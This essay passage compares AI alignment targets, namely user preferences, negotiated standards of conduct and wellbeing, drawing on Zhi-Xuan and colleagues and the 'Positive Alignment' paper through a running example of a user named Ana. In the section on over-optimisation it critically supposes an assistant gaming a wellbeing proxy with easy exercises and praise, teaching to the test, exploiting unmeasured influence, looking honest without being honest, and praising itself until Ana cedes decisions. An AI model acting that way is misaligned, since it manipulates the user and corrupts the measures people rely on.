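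Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make that explicit. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. An AI tutor would follow the ethics of teaching, and an AI mediator would have to be impartial. A personal assistant might have to be honest with Ana, carry out her reasonable requests, remind her when a request conflicts with her plans, and never encourage a craving just because it is easy to satisfy. Her sister and her employer would also have some say in what such assistants may do, since the assistants' plans affect them.

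A preferentist could accept most of these criticisms and still keep preferences as the target. If people can't rank everything, the assistant can use ranges of numbers instead of single ones. If people care about others, it can use a function that includes other people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss such models and consider them partial solutions. A preferentist can also say that Ana prefers a novel she has written herself, so a ghostwritten one never satisfied her preferences.

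The preferentist can then ask what justifies the standards. Suppose an assistant should be honest with Ana because she, and nearly everyone else, would choose an honest assistant after thinking about it. The standards would then still rest on preferences, in this case preferences about assistants. Negotiated standards would also depend on what the negotiators want and how badly they need an agreement, as when the sister in the earlier example accepted a worse plan because she had more to lose.

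This is a good reply to the complaint that preferences are too crude. It is less convincing about people who change, because a richer model of Ana's preferences is still a model of Ana at a particular time. A rule against cultivating cravings applies whoever she becomes, and an assistant can follow it without deciding which Ana is the real one. A defender of negotiated standards can also say that a negotiator must offer reasons others could accept. The sister may badly want Ana to stop writing, but the strength of her wish doesn't give anyone else a reason to agree to it.

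### Training for flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research has concentrated too much on preventing harm. It compares the field to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness before it also began to study what makes lives go well. The team includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

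They argue that training on preferences leads away from flourishing because people may prefer flattery to truth, a quick answer to understanding, and an engaging conversation to an insight. They don't choose between theories of wellbeing. They expect pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtues to support one another. For example, patience can help someone finish a project that makes her happy.

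Laukkonen and colleagues would change every stage of training. Developers now filter harmful text out of the training data, and they could add more examples of considerate conversation and of ethical thought from many cultures. Later in training, a model could learn from conversations that last months, so that it can detect when a request conflicts with the user's stated goals. Its memory could give more weight to lasting projects than to impulses. Ana's assistant would then remember at ten in the evening what she told it at breakfast.

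Their most interesting measure is whether a model helps someone complete a task while making her better able to do it alone. An assistant that showed Ana why her middle chapters drag would do well, provided she could fix the next book without its help, while one that drafted her chapters for her would do badly. Because flourishing takes years to observe, they also suggest quicker signs, such as whether a person feels more autonomous, more competent and closer to others.

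Existing benchmarks measure something much narrower. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, current tests such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark mostly score a model's answers to single questions. MoReBench uses expert-written rubrics to score how a model reasons about a moral problem under five ethical frameworks, without requiring one correct answer. Delphi, an earlier system, let researchers test how well a model could predict the moral judgements of a fairly uniform group of people. Other tests cover dimensions of a good life such as wonder, humility and community.

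A high score on any of these would show that a model can say sensible things about how to live, but not that anyone lives better as a result. The advice in the UK trial was reasonable, yet it made no lasting difference.

*Positive Alignment* is a position paper with no experiment. Its claim that preferences and flourishing diverge is plausible and fits the earlier findings about flattering advice. There is much less evidence that the proposed training would work. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms, and suggest that training a model towards good aims might similarly prevent faults such as flattery. Because a language model isn't a patient, the comparison is more a reason to run the experiment than to expect a particular result.

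The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic ran the nearest thing to a test, asking about a thousand people to help write principles for a language model. The resulting model was less socially biased and did equally well on standard benchmarks. So members of the public can write principles that change how a model behaves, but nobody measured whether this model's users flourished.

### What an assistant could still over-optimise

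Wellbeing is a more attractive target than clicks, but an assistant that maximises an estimate of wellbeing is still maximising a proxy. If the estimate depends partly on how competent Ana feels, the assistant could raise it by setting her easy exercises and praising her for them. A test of whether she can write a good chapter unaided is harder to game, though the assistant might then teach her only what the test covers.

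The five limits that Kanwal and Tran propose would help, but a powerful optimiser would tend to push up to each of them. If the measure of influence misses some way of influencing Ana, the assistant has every reason to find it, because it can then raise her estimated wellbeing without using any of its allowance. Errors in a limit therefore matter more as the assistant becomes more capable, just as errors in a goal do.

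Standards of conduct are different because they need not be quantities to maximise. An assistant following the rule "Don't deceive her" gains nothing by seeking out more chances to be honest. But developers still have to train the assistant to follow the rule, usually by having people or another AI system judge its answers. If they reward answers that look honest, looking honest becomes a proxy for being honest. Following a rule is a safer target than maximising a score only if training produces an assistant that follows the rule.

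### Who decides what is good for her

An assistant that aims at Ana's good, not just what she asks for, may have to refuse her something. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from guidance imposed on her. Blocking the videos at ten is acceptable if Ana asked for it, but paternalistic if a developer decided she watches too many.

Like Alice, though, Ana may agree in the morning and change her mind at night. Her agreement has no effect if the assistant gives way whenever she objects, but an assistant that never gives way is overruling an adult about how she spends her own evening. She could settle this in advance by choosing how strongly it should resist. For example, a ten-minute wait before the videos start would leave the decision with her but give the impulse time to pass. This works for small things, but it is much less clear what the assistant should do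 if she asked it five years ago never to let her give up the novel.

Her consent is also worth less if the assistant has influenced what she consents to. An assistant that had spent a year praising its own judgement could easily get her permission to make more of her decisions.

Developers currently make many of these choices. Anthropic published a constitution of about eighty pages for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec that they disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky. Chinese law requires generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", as the Communist Party defines them.

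Laukkonen and colleagues would rather spread these decisions among many groups. Communities could write their own standards, and companies or charities could sell sets of values that work with any model, such as a package for parents who homeschool. Ana could then choose an assistant that shared her idea of a good life. But a market responds to what people buy. If she picks her package at ten in the evening, she may pick the one with the best videos, and sellers will learn to compete on videos.

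Developers can't avoid these decisions by going back to preferences. Counting Ana's clicks treats her judgement at the moment she clicks as the authority on her life, while counting her ratings gives that authority to her judgement just after she has read an answer. In both cases, the developer usually chooses which judgement counts.

### Whether two assistants should behave alike

Two assistants that both aimed to satisfy the later Ana could behave very differently and both succeed completely. One might turn her into a contented novelist and the other into a contented viewer of videos, and each Ana would give her own life a 10. This difference would remain even if both assistants knew everything about her, because the later preferences they are trying to satisfy don't exist until one of them creates them.

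Two assistants that served Ana's current preferences would agree more often, provided they recorded them on the same day. Two that followed *Constructive Alignment* would agree only if their designers had chosen the same baseline and limits. Two that shared a set of standards for assistants would both refuse to deceive her, but one might still suggest a sabbatical and the other a job near her sister.

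That seems roughly right. Ana can't easily tell whether an assistant is manipulating her, so she needs every assistant to be honest, but they don't all need to recommend the same life. If the novel and the sister are on a par, neither plan is a mistake, and the choice should be hers.

Laukkonen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to handle questions that reasonable people disagree about. It can present the full range of defensible answers, let the user choose a point of view, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. The third makes sense for a model that has to represent a society, but would be a strange way to advise one person. If 60% of people would put the sister first, Ana could ask the same question on two evenings and get opposite advice by chance.

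Presenting the range suits her better, since the assistant would set out the case for the novel and the case for her sister, then let her decide. But a very capable assistant would know which case was likely to move her more, and how much her choice depended on the order in which she heard them. Two assistants could truthfully describe the same two options and still lead her to different lives.
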